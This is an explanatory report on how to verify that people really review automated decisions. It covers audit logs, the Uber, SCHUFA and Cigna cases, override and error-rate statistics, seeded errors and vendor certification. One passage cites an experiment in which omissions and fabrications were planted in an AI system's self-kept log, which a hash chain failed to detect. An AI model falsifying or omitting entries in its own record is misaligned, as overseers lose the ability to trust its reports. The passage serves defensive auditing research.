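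One objection to the criterion is that it is nearly true by definition, because Janssen assumes a "bare" log without information about authority or origin and then shows that nobody can recover that information from it. Janssen accepts that the criterion may be trivial if the records organisations already keep contain the typing and relations. A planned experiment would test this by giving three panels of experts the same cases with different records: a bare log, a log that also traces where information came from, and the full record. If the panel with the bare log does as well as the panel with the full record on questions that depend on relations, the criterion fails. The July 2026 report has no results, and Janssen had not yet recruited participants.

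The test also seems stricter than legal practice. Regulators and courts can combine several sources and draw inferences from them. If a lender sent each of 3,000 refusal letters exactly seven minutes after the recommendation, an investigator could reasonably conclude that no person was deciding when to send them. In Janssen's terms, a bare log can raise a suspicion but cannot establish a finding, though a court might well accept less evidence than the test requires. The test is probably more useful to a lender designing its records than to a regulator deciding what to believe.

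Janssen stresses that meeting the criterion is not enough. The record may omit awkward cases, misclassify events or come from someone acting in bad faith. An officer can write "payslips match stated income" without having compared them, and the regulator will then get a clear but false answer from the record. A truthful record also does not correct a review that was late or incompetent.

### Timestamps, hashes and signatures

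After a complaint, the lender has an obvious motive to improve its notes. Several technical methods can show that nobody has done so.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a hash usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single digit in the file, say from €1,900 to €2,900, gives a completely different hash. If the lender safely stores the hash of a review record on 12 March and an investigator calculates the same hash from the record in November, the record has not changed since 12 March.

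In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so if someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The lender's own IT staff could recalculate the whole chain after making a change, but this would be detectable if the lender had regularly sent the latest hash to an independent party.

A digital signature connects the record to the holder of a particular secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A timestamp from the lender's own computer is only as reliable as its clock. An independent timestamping service can sign the hash together with the time, which shows that the record existed by then. With these methods, the lender could not add a careful reason to officer 3's notes in November and pass it off as part of the March record.

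*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) points out that a valid signature does not show that a record includes every relevant fact or that its claims are true. If an officer types "payslips checked" without opening them, the signature preserves the false statement. The paper's signed format also does not prevent someone from deleting a record.

Omissions are especially hard to detect from inside a log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an AI system's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The test was small, but a hash chain would miss omissions in a larger one too, because an event that never entered the log has no entry to alter, and all the hashes and signatures still match.

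An investigator can therefore disprove a claim of complete review from a log more easily than prove one. A single authentic refusal letter, sent before anybody opened the application, would refute the lender's claim that its officers reviewed every case before deciding it. But 12,000 signed review records would not rule out a 12,001st application that nobody reviewed. To rule that out, the investigator needs a count from another source, such as the number of letters that an outside printing company produced.

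### When an AI agent takes many steps

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring system with an AI agent that chooses some of its own steps. The agent collects bank statements, searches credit files, calculates what the applicant can afford and drafts the decision. This takes 40 steps, and an officer approves only the last. At step 6, the agent picks the credit file of a different person with the same name. The officer reads a tidy summary at step 40 and approves the refusal. Even if every field in the review record for step 40 were filled in, an outsider could still not find the error from it.

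The record therefore has to cover every step from the user's request to the final action. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) recommends linking the request, the data retrieved, the intermediate reasoning, the agent's use of other software, the results of checks, the human approval and the final action. According to the paper, vehicle software must already be traceable end to end, but no equivalent requirement exists for agents in power systems, robotics and communication networks.

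*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides responsibility for logs between companies. Developers build logs that capture inputs, actions, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. Deployers configure the logs for their own use and protect them from tampering. If agents from different companies work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them must keep the records consistent. An agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a result, so a lender, for example, should keep both the credit file the agent retrieved and the agent's explanation for choosing that file.

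Each approval needs its own entry in this chain. *Auditable Agents* (2026) warns that a dashboard that records every prompt and tool name can still fail as an audit trail if it omits approvals. The lender's log should distinguish steps that a rule allowed automatically from steps that an officer approved. If the log marks both as "allowed", nobody can tell later how much of the work a person saw.

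The lender should also record why a step did or did not reach an officer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, though it did not observe reviewers' decisions. If the agent refers only credit searches it rates as uncertain, and it gave the wrong file at step 6 a high confidence rating, no officer had a chance to object. An investigator would need the referral rule in force that day and the agent's confidence rating to discover this.

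*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* argues that approving all 40 steps one by one can encourage people to rely too heavily on the machine, and that an approval for a defined batch of actions remains checkable. For instance, an officer might authorise the agent to send up to 200 payment reminders by Friday to customers less than 30 days late. The record must then contain these limits, the officer's authority and any later withdrawal of the approval. An outsider can check each reminder against the limits and would see that a letter to a customer 45 days late was not covered by the approval.

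Kainan and Hershman have designed a record for this kind of work. Software outside the agent's reach logs each session. When the task is finished, the software produces a signed statement that identifies the result and contains the hashes of the session logs. The statement also names the agent software, the accountable owner and, where the organisation provides them, the tools, the policies and any human reviewers. A checkpoint then blocks the result if the statement is missing or breaks a policy. At the lender, the checkpoint could stand between the agent's decision and the letter to the applicant.

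Both authors work for JFrog, which sells products that store and manage other companies' software, and the design needs such a store. They describe the components but do not report any system in operation, so it is unknown how well the design would work in practice.

The signed statement also records more about the agent than about the reviewer. It must name an owner but generally need not name a reviewer, although an organisation can set its checkpoint to block work without one. The reviewer's entry is a login or an email address. The statement has no separate fields for what the reviewer saw, how long the review took or why the reviewer approved, so the lender would have to look for these in the session logs or add its own review record.

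In one illustration, the same developer is both owner and reviewer of a piece of code. In another, a customer service agent denies a refund in 17 seconds. The statement for that decision lists a support department's email address as the owner and lists no reviewer. If the customer complained, the company could use the statement to show which refund policy it had given the agent, but it would have no evidence that a person had considered the case.

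## How to tell real review from approval on paper

A lender could hold 12,000 complete review records for March even if nobody had really reviewed anything. An officer can fill in every field by opening a file, typing a plausible reason and agreeing with the system. Courts have had to decide whether such involvement counts as meaningful under Article 22 of the GDPR, and their rulings give some idea of what persuades them.

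### What the courts looked for

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers whom it accused of fraud. It told the Dutch courts that its software had only flagged the cases and that a specialised team had then investigated each one under internal protocols. Two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation as showing "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq.

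The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view on 4 April 2023. It found that the human intervention was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge its employees had. It had also not explained how they influenced the decisions, as the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted three of the drivers or heard their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a suspended driver before deciding whether to make the suspension permanent.

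The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber stated that it had interviewed that driver in person before closing the account. Nobody disputed this, so the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened.

Both courts considered much the same procedure, but the first accepted Uber's description of it, while the second wanted to know what the employees had actually done. Requiring two people to agree did not help Uber, because both could approve a file without reading it. The interview helped because it took place outside the software and gave somebody a chance to change their mind. A note that an officer telephoned an applicant about a strange payslip might help the lender in a similar way.

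Uber told journalists that it had robust processes, including meaningful human review, and that the rulings concerned only a few drivers between 2018 and 2020. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties for not complying with the April decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, of €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The French authority's summary, CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), says that Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings, with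 a "complete absence of human intervention".

Uber has appealed. According to Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company denies ever automating permanent deactivations. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The 2023 ruling is more useful to the lender than the fine, because the appeal court had to decide whether the employees who took part had done enough, whereas the authority found that no human took part at all.

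In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied Article 22 by considering how much a decision depends on the machine's output. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates credit scores and supplies them to banks. A woman whom the Court calls OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend.

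The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court of Justice was worried about a gap in the applicant's protection if the score were treated as only a preparatory step. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score's logic because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not know how the score worked. Because the score counts as a decision, the GDPR prohibits it unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the law or the company must provide safeguards, including a right to human intervention.

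The judgment concerned a score that one company calculated and another used. The lender may be responsible for both steps, because it runs the vendor's system for its own loans. But the reasoning suggests that Article 22 still applies if the score has already determined the decision, even when a loan officer handles the application afterwards.

An overall override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change or reject, can hide this. Suppose the system recommends refusing 3,000 of March's 12,000 applications, and the officers override 240 of its recommendations. If only 30 of those overrides turn a refusal into a loan, the officers still refuse 99% of the applicants the system recommended refusing. The other 210 overrides show that officers will refuse people the system would have accepted, which doesn't help an applicant like OQ.

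The Court did not say what percentage counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. It also did not discuss a reviewer who checks every payslip and finds that the system was right in 99 cases out of 100. That reviewer's figures would match those of a colleague who checks nothing, so the lender needs other evidence to tell them apart.

### Cigna's batch denials

An obvious check is how long reviewers spend on each case. In March 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that the American health insurer Cigna used an algorithm to flag claims for tests and procedures that weren't on its accepted list for the patient's diagnosis. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former employees said that Cigna's doctors signed rejections of the flagged claims in batches without opening the patients'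 files. One former doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, all the denials would have taken about 100 hours. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the same period, which would have taken about 40 hours.

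Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that nobody was denied care because the reviews took place after treatment. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. A spokesperson told the trade publication Becker's that the company "categorically" disagreed with this account of its process (*Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*). Becker's reported in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* that two Cigna members filed a class action in California that July.

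The figures are hard to dismiss because they come from Cigna's own records. The company sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many of these cases they had handled. Former doctors said the numbers were denials. It is unclear how many claims the same system approved, so the documents do not show what proportion of patients it turned down.

A single denial would have revealed much less. One patient, himself a physician, received a letter signed by a medical director saying his $350 blood test was not "medically necessary". On paper, a qualified person had made that decision. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on appeal, and the patient won only when an outside doctor reviewed the case, seven months after the test.

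Most patients would not have gone that far. Cigna estimated in one document that 5% of people would appeal against a denial of this kind. If an organisation cites a small number of appeals as proof of careful review, the number may only show that people gave up, especially where the sums are a few hundred dollars.

### Experiments on reviewers

Reviewers who take time over a case may still follow a bad recommendation. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

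The researchers first had 500 people perform a task that measured their effort and play a game that measured how far others could trust them with money. They used the results to train two AI systems, one optimised for accuracy and the other for fairness with respect to gender and nationality. The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to, either with a recommendation from one of the systems or without any.

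The professionals followed the accuracy-optimised system just as readily as the fair one. The accuracy-optimised system favoured men and Germans, and its advice moved their choices against women and Italians. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender, but they still overrode some of its recommendations to suit their own prejudices. At a bank using the fair system, a regulator who took every override as a sign of healthy scepticism would sometimes mistake discrimination for real review.

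In interviews afterwards, participants tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The study recommends monitoring the combined results of people and AI, as well as reviewing the overrides.

These findings don't show how many ordinary mistakes a loan officer would catch. Discrimination of this kind is a pattern across many decisions, and a reviewer with one file may see only a reasonable preference for one candidate. The professionals might have done much better with errors visible in a single file, such as the system reading €1,900 from a payslip that shows €2,900.

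Other research suggests that reviewers question AI advice selectively. Gaudeul and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in which police officers were more likely to follow AI advice that matched their professional intuition. If loan officers behave the same way, they will tend to miss the system's errors when they would have made the same errors themselves.

HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a newer University of Washington experiment on how far people follow biased AI hiring advice. In each of four trials, participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally well qualified, and details such as a name or a post in an Asian student union signalled their race. Participants had no AI advice in the first trial. In the others, they saw advice from a simulated AI system that was neutral, moderately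 biased or severely biased, and their choices mirrored its bias. The bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their own unconscious associations.

Both experiments used artificial decisions, partly because getting access to real hiring data is "almost impossible", according to Aylin Caliskan, the senior author of the Washington study. Real officers have more experience of their own products and may worry more about a bad loan, but they also have a queue of 150 files and a manager who wants it cleared. It is hard to say whether they would do better or worse than the participants.

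The lender can measure how much the recommendation sways its officers by copying the experiments' design on a small scale. For example, it could take 200 old applications that the system recommended refusing and divide them at random into two groups of 100. Officers who have never seen the files would decide the first group with the recommendation on the screen and the second without it. If they refused 92 applicants in the first group and 61 in the second, the recommendation would be changing roughly 31 decisions in every 100.

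This result would count against a lender's claim that it does not draw strongly on the score. The officers may still have been right to be influenced, since the system may have used relevant information about those applicants that the officers lacked. To find out, the lender has to know which recommendations were mistaken.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor's checklist

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. In May 2026 it published a list of ways to check whether people can really supervise an automated system. European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* develops ideas from European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions, but a bank or an employer can use it too. Several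 items call for measurement:

- **Overrides and errors:** how often reviewers override the system and what share of its errors they detect, with regular reports to management.
- **Reaction time:** how long reviewers take on average.
- **Workload:** a maximum number of cases per shift, with no other tasks during oversight work.
- **Log sampling:** an audit of a set share of decision logs, for instance 10%, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes.
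- **Injected anomalies:** false cases that the organisation introduces regularly, recording how quickly and accurately reviewers respond.

The list also suggests testing reviewers from time to time without the system's help, much as the experiments did. For decisions with serious effects, it calls for more than one person to review the case independently and for the organisation to record how often they disagree. The Uber case suggests why independence matters. If the second reviewer sees that the first has already agreed, the lender may pay for a second review without getting a separate opinion.

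The EDPS describes the checklist as a self-assessment tool that is not designed for formal compliance assessment. A lender could not claim to have satisfied Article 22 or the AI Act just because it had ticked every box. The checklist also sets no pass marks, so an organisation could truthfully tick the "maximum workload" box with a limit of 500 files a shift. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a guide for people who design and carry out reviews, states that it is not a checklist because not every question suits every process.

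The EDPS also warns against using reviewers to make up for a bad system. If a system often needs human correction to avoid harm, the institution should deal with the faults before putting it into use. A lender whose officers catch 900 serious mistakes a month should therefore not treat that number only as a success, because it also suggests that the system is faulty.

### What review times can show

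All the figures for the lender in the rest of this section are invented. Its four reviewers have 160 hours each in March, or 640 hours in total, which allows 3.2 minutes per recommendation. In the event log, the median review took 9 seconds.

A median of 9 seconds means that the officers spent 9 seconds or less on each of at least 6,000 files, half the total. Someone who reads 240 words a minute can read 36 words in that time. The review of application 7714, in which an officer compared two payslips with the applicant's stated income, took seven and a half minutes.

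The nine-second figure needs an explanation, and there may be a good one. The 6,000 quickest reviews took at most 15 hours in total, which leaves 625 hours for the others, or more than six minutes each. Perhaps the officers deal quickly with small loans to existing customers who have excellent scores, and spend longer on doubtful cases. That would be sensible, and probably better than spending 3.2 minutes on every applicant.

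The mean can help check this explanation. If it is close to three minutes, the officers did spend much longer on some files. If it is 12 seconds, all 12,000 reviews took 40 hours, and the regulator will want to know how four people spent the other 600 hours. Cigna's 1.2 seconds was a mean, so it already included the time spent on any careful reviews.

The lender should also look at which files the officers closed quickly. A nine-second review is easier to defend for a €500 overdraft than for the refusal of an applicant who scored two points below the threshold. If the system's reason for a refusal was low income and nobody opened the payslips, according to the log, the officer cannot have checked that reason in the file. An officer who has three files open at once for six minutes may appear to have spent six minutes on each.

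The log may also make a careful reviewer look careless. If officers read the documents in another program and open the review screen only to enter their decision, the vendor's log will record only the last 9 seconds of a much longer review. The lender could show this by matching the two programs' logs, if it has kept both.

Very short review times can rule out a proper review, but long ones are weak evidence of good work. The recorded time includes breaks such as lunch, and an officer can spend four minutes on a file and still miss an incorrect income figure.

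### What an override rate can show

The lender's officers overrode 240 of the 12,000 recommendations, a rate of 2%. DLA Piper, commenting on the checklist, notes that when there are almost no overrides, the system may be excellent or the reviewers may rely on it too much. Readers cannot tell which from the rate alone.

Reviewers can override a recommendation that is wrong or one that is right. The override rate is the sum of the two:

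o = e·d + (1 − e)·f

Here o is the override rate, e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, d is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch, and f is the share of correct recommendations that they override by mistake. The result is meaningful only if the lender first defines "wrong". A recommendation is better defined as wrong if the lender's own rules would not support it, given the true facts available at the time, than if the borrower later defaults. A borrower who loses a job and defaults does not prove that the recommendation was wrong in March.

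If e is 5%, 600 of the 12,000 recommendations are wrong and 11,400 are right. The same 240 overrides could then come from very different reviewers.

| Errors caught (d) | Correct outputs overridden (f) | Wrong recommendations caught, of 600 | Correct recommendations overridden, of 11,400 | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 240 | 0 | 360 |
| 20% | about 1.05% | 120 | 120 | 480 |
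| 2% | 2% | 12 | 228 | 588 |
| 0% | about 2.1% | 0 | 240 | 600 |

In the first row, every override is justified, though the officers still miss most of the errors. In the third row, they override right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, so they do no better than picking files at random. In the last row, every override is a mistake. All four groups would report the same override rate to the regulator, and each could produce a log of 240 overrides with a reason for each.

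The override rate does limit d, the share of errors caught. Officers cannot have caught more errors than they made overrides, so d can be no higher than o divided by e. With 2% overrides and 5% errors, d is at most 40%. If officers had made only 12 overrides in March, they could have caught at most 2% of the errors, whatever they wrote in their notes. An override rate can therefore be enough to prove that review was ineffective if the error rate is known, but not that review worked.

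The hard part is finding e. The vendor's accuracy figures come from other data, and the repayment history is not enough because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The most direct method is to have experienced officers decide a random sample of March's cases again from the original documents, without seeing the recommendation or the first decision.

A 10% sample, the example in the EDPS checklist, would contain 1,200 cases. At an error rate of 5%, about 60 of those recommendations would be wrong. If the first reviewers had caught 24 of the 60, the estimate of d would be 40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 29% to 53%. The sample would also show how many correct recommendations they had overridden.

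At ten minutes a case, the second review would take 200 hours, almost a third of the officers' total working time in March. A small lender could do it once a year, or use a smaller sample and accept a less precise result. It would still have to decide what to do when the experienced officers disagree with one another, as they probably often will in lending.

Sampling only the 240 overrides would be cheaper and would reveal how many were justified, but it would miss every error that nobody caught.

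### Planted errors

A lender can measure d directly by slipping seeded errors, which are recommendations it knows are wrong, into the queue, because it knows exactly how many it planted. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray pictures of real luggage.

The lender might take an old application, change the income the system read so that it no longer matches the payslip, and let the system recommend a refusal. It might also attach the credit file of someone else with the same name. The test files must look like ordinary ones, and the lender must remove them before any letter goes out. The EDPS recommends planting anomalies only when the exercise does not harm individuals or the reviewers' performance.

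Suppose the lender plants 100 errors over the month and the officers catch 62. The best estimate of d is 62%, but another 100 errors would probably have given a somewhat different result. Wilson's formula, a standard method for percentages, gives a 95% interval of about 52% to 71%. The lender can reasonably say that its officers catch more than half of errors like these, but not that they catch two-thirds. With 400 planted errors and the same success rate, the interval would narrow to about 57% to 67%.

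The total can hide large differences between officers. If each of the four received 25 planted errors, they might have caught 22, 20, 15 and 5. The interval is about 70% to 96% for the officer who caught 22, and 9% to 39% for the one who caught 5. Intervals for individual officers are wide, but these two do not overlap. The lender should find out why the results differ before it blames anyone, because the fourth officer may have had the heaviest caseload.

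The results also have to be consistent with the error and override rates. If officers catch 62% of errors and 5% of recommendations are wrong, they should override at least 3.1% of all cases. Yet they overrode only 2% of ordinary files. Even at 52%, the bottom of the interval, the override rate should have been at least 2.6%.

Something must therefore be wrong with one of the numbers. The system may make fewer errors than the lender thought. A detection rate of 62% would fit an error rate of about 3.2%, if the officers never overrode a correct recommendation. Or the planted errors may have been easier to spot than real ones, in which case the officers catch fewer than 62% of real errors. A regulator who received only the seeded-error result would have no reason to suspect a problem, which is a good reason to ask for both figures.

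A seeded test also can't show how often officers reject correct recommendations, because it contains none. An officer who rejected everything would catch all 100 planted errors but harm the lender's customers. The lender therefore has to check ordinary files as well to estimate f. It must also limit the number of planted errors, since people tend to find more of what they are looking for when it turns up often. Planting 100 in a month raises the share of wrong recommendations in the queue from 5% to about 5.8%, which officers are unlikely to notice. Planting 1,000 would make errors easier to catch during the test than in ordinary work.

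### How people can game the measures

Once a regulator or manager starts looking at a number, people have a reason to improve it, and most of these numbers are easier to improve than the reviews themselves. For example, the lender could ask its vendor to disable the "approve" button for the first minute. The median time would rise from 9 seconds to at least 60, even if officers spent the extra time on something other than the review.

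An override quota is worse, because it harms applicants. If a manager lets officers know that the regulator expects an override rate of about 2%, an officer who is short of overrides at the end of the month can reject a few sound recommendations. The officers would then move towards the third row of the table, while the override rate stayed where the manager wanted it. A second review of the overrides would expose this, since few of them would be justified.

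Officers can also learn to recognise planted errors. The test files may all have application numbers out of sequence, or arrive on the first Monday of the month, and one officer who notices can tell the others. Their detection rate could then rise to 90% while they still miss as many real errors as before. The lender may also be tempted to plant errors that nobody could miss, such as an applicant aged 212. A description of the planted errors is therefore nearly as important as the score, and someone outside the lending department should choose the errors.

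Log sampling can also be manipulated. If the head of lending selects the 1,200 cases for the second review, the sample will probably favour cases that officers reviewed carefully. A random draw prevents this, provided that the lender records how it made the draw and does not repeat it until it likes the result. Lenders can also get around workload limits by relabelling files. For example, a lender can keep each officer to 40 "reviews" a day by calling the other 110 files "pre-cleared".

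Written reasons are harder to fake in bulk, though officers can paste the same one into many records. Software can count identical entries in seconds, and a person can then compare them with the files. If 9,000 of a lender's records for March contain the words "payslips match stated income", the entries may all be accurate. But if 400 of those applicants are self-employed and never submitted a payslip, officers probably pasted the words without checking those files.

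## What vendor certificates fail to cover

A lender that cannot explain its nine-second reviews may present the vendor's certificate instead. The certificate may be unreliable even about the product, because the product may have changed since the assessment and the examiner may have seen only what the vendor chose to show.

### When the system in use is not the one assessed

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a retailer that buys a system for screening job applications, which the vendor has assessed for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later starts using it to evaluate existing employees for promotion. The department feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, which the original model was not trained or tested on, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings. The vendor's declaration of conformity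 is still on file and still accurate about the system the vendor sold, but it does not cover these changes.

Schnurr thinks these changes would probably count as a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate them. The retailer would then become the provider of the modified system and would need a new conformity assessment, although the European Commission's Blue Guide on product rules lets a company skip tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. An HR department that thought it was adjusting a purchased tool would have taken on a vendor's duties, probably without telling the legal department.

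An organisation can also become a provider by giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. Data Protection Report gives the example of building an agent on top of a chatbot to sift CVs. The chatbot may have come with certificates, but none covered choosing between job applicants. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* adds that the chatbot's vendor cannot avoid high-risk status merely by saying that it excludes such uses.

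Under the amended text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page, a lender that puts its own name on a high-risk system can agree by contract with the vendor to allocate the provider's duties differently. The article does not provide for this when a lender substantially modifies a system or gives it a new high-risk purpose.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. Schnurr's retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones, or retrain it every year on recent applications. It might also adjust the scoring weights and the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings screen. The last change alters neither the code nor the training data, but the system may then make different mistakes about different people.

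The credit-scoring system has a similar setting, its cut-off score. Suppose the vendor measured its published error rate with a cut-off of 560, and the lender lowers this to 530 to gain customers. If 900 applicants a month score between 530 and 559, the system now recommends 900 more loans a month. The published error rate doesn't cover these loans, so the lender has no figure for how many of the 900 recommendations are wrong. Whether the new setting counts as a substantial modification would depend largely on whether the original assessment covered a range of cut-offs.

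The vendor can also change the system without the lender's involvement, for instance by replacing its language model with a newer one. If that is a substantial modification, the vendor has to carry out the new assessment. The lender may not learn of the change unless it compares the version number in its event log with the one in the declaration.

A certificate can lose its value even when nobody changes the certified product. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital connects four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward after surgery and raises the alarm sooner for those the first system rated high-risk. The first vendor then releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system now receives risk ratings that mean something slightly different from those in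 its own tests, and it may miss patients who are getting worse. The update probably needs no new assessment, and all four vendors can truthfully say their own products conform.

A good assessment can, however, allow for change. A vendor can specify in advance which settings customers may alter and how it will update the model, and then test the whole range. Schnurr points out that vendors can choose strategically how broad to make the initial assessment, since a broader one leaves less for others to reassess later. The lender can ask for the list of planned changes and compare it with its own settings, which might take an afternoon. The comparison is harder for a hospital with four vendors, because no vendor has to include the other vendors' products in its list. Schnurr recommends that the Commission publish examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial.

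### When the vendor pays the examiner

Even if the product has not changed, the lender depends on how closely the examiner looked at it. In a case about breast implants, an established outside examiner missed a fraud that went on for years.

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved kind. It had appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to audit its quality system for EU certification. TÜV inspected the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always announcing the visit in advance, and did not examine the implants or the company's business records. The French authorities established the fraud in 2010, and PIP became insolvent.

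Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using an approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the law had required TÜV to do.

In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general obligation to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at business records. But once there was evidence that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties. TÜV therefore had no duty to read the manufacturer's invoices until it had such evidence, even though the invoices might have provided it.

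The Court also held that notified bodies take part in certification to protect the product's end users. It left national law to decide when a patient can claim damages from a body that culpably fails in its duties (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*).

The national courts disagreed. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017. In France, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence had cleared TÜV in 2015, but the Court of Cassation quashed that ruling in 2018, and in May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held that TÜV had been negligent. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* examines what the 2017 judgment meant for such damages claims. Recovering money from a certifier can take a long time and may fail, as the German claim did. The Paris decision came eleven years after the fraud emerged.

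PIP deceived TÜV too, and the case does not prove that TÜV's fees made it lenient. An examiner who announces each visit and relies on the manufacturer's documents can miss a fraud without being lenient. The EU later required notified bodies to audit medical device manufacturers without warning at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act provides for periodic audits but does not require them to be unannounced. Vendors of credit-scoring systems normally assess their own products, so no outside examiner is involved.

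The American start-up Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar examinations. In 2026, an anonymous writer, DeepDelver, published what were described as leaked reports in *Delve* and accused the company of selling fake compliance. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the writer alleged that Delve's platform generated audit conclusions before the observation periods had ended, and that it marked controls as effective although evidence was missing for access reviews, logging or incident response tests. The American Bazaar quotes a further allegation, that customers received "fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests, and processes that never happened".

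Delve denies this. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says that it does not conduct audits or issue compliance reports, and that its platform collects information and helps customers meet requirements. According to IANS Research, Delve also says that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence was standard templates.

None of these accounts is a finding by a court or a regulator. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, had not verified the allegations but thought them specific enough to take seriously. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve has left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backed it. Captain Compliance offers privacy audits itself, and a company can leave an investor for many reasons, so the departure adds little evidence about the reports.

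Delve's answer depends on independent auditors having done the testing. Whoever is right in the dispute, a lender whose vendor has a SOC 2 report can check whether that is true of the report it was given. It can ask the accounting firm which of its employees tested the controls and when, and look for signs that the tests concerned this particular vendor. If the report describes a sample of 25 software changes, the vendor should be able to name them. Descriptions that would fit any company are a reason to ask more questions, though standard wording is common in honest reports too.

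There are good reasons not to dismiss a report just because the vendor paid for it. Somebody has to pay, and one shared examination saves every customer from commissioning its own. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their financial statements, and an accounting firm that signs false opinions can lose its licence and its other clients. But an examiner has less to fear for its reputation if nobody reads its reports closely. Chio, chief executive of Coverbase, argues that when a vendor hands over a SOC 2 report, "everyone breathes a little easier and moves on".

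### How much firms rely on vendors' assurances

The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed financial firms about their use of AI in the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full survey.

Third-party products made up 39% of all the AI systems that firms reported. Among the systems that firms rated as highly material, meaning those that matter most to their business, the share was 53%, compared with 35% in 2024. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, adds that firms gave this rating to only about 7% of systems in 2026, against 16% two years earlier, but that the number of highly material systems still rose. Since the third-party share rose too, the number of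 highly material third-party systems in the survey must have grown by more than half. Some of that growth may come from a different mix of firms, and the regulators caution against comparing the surveys directly.

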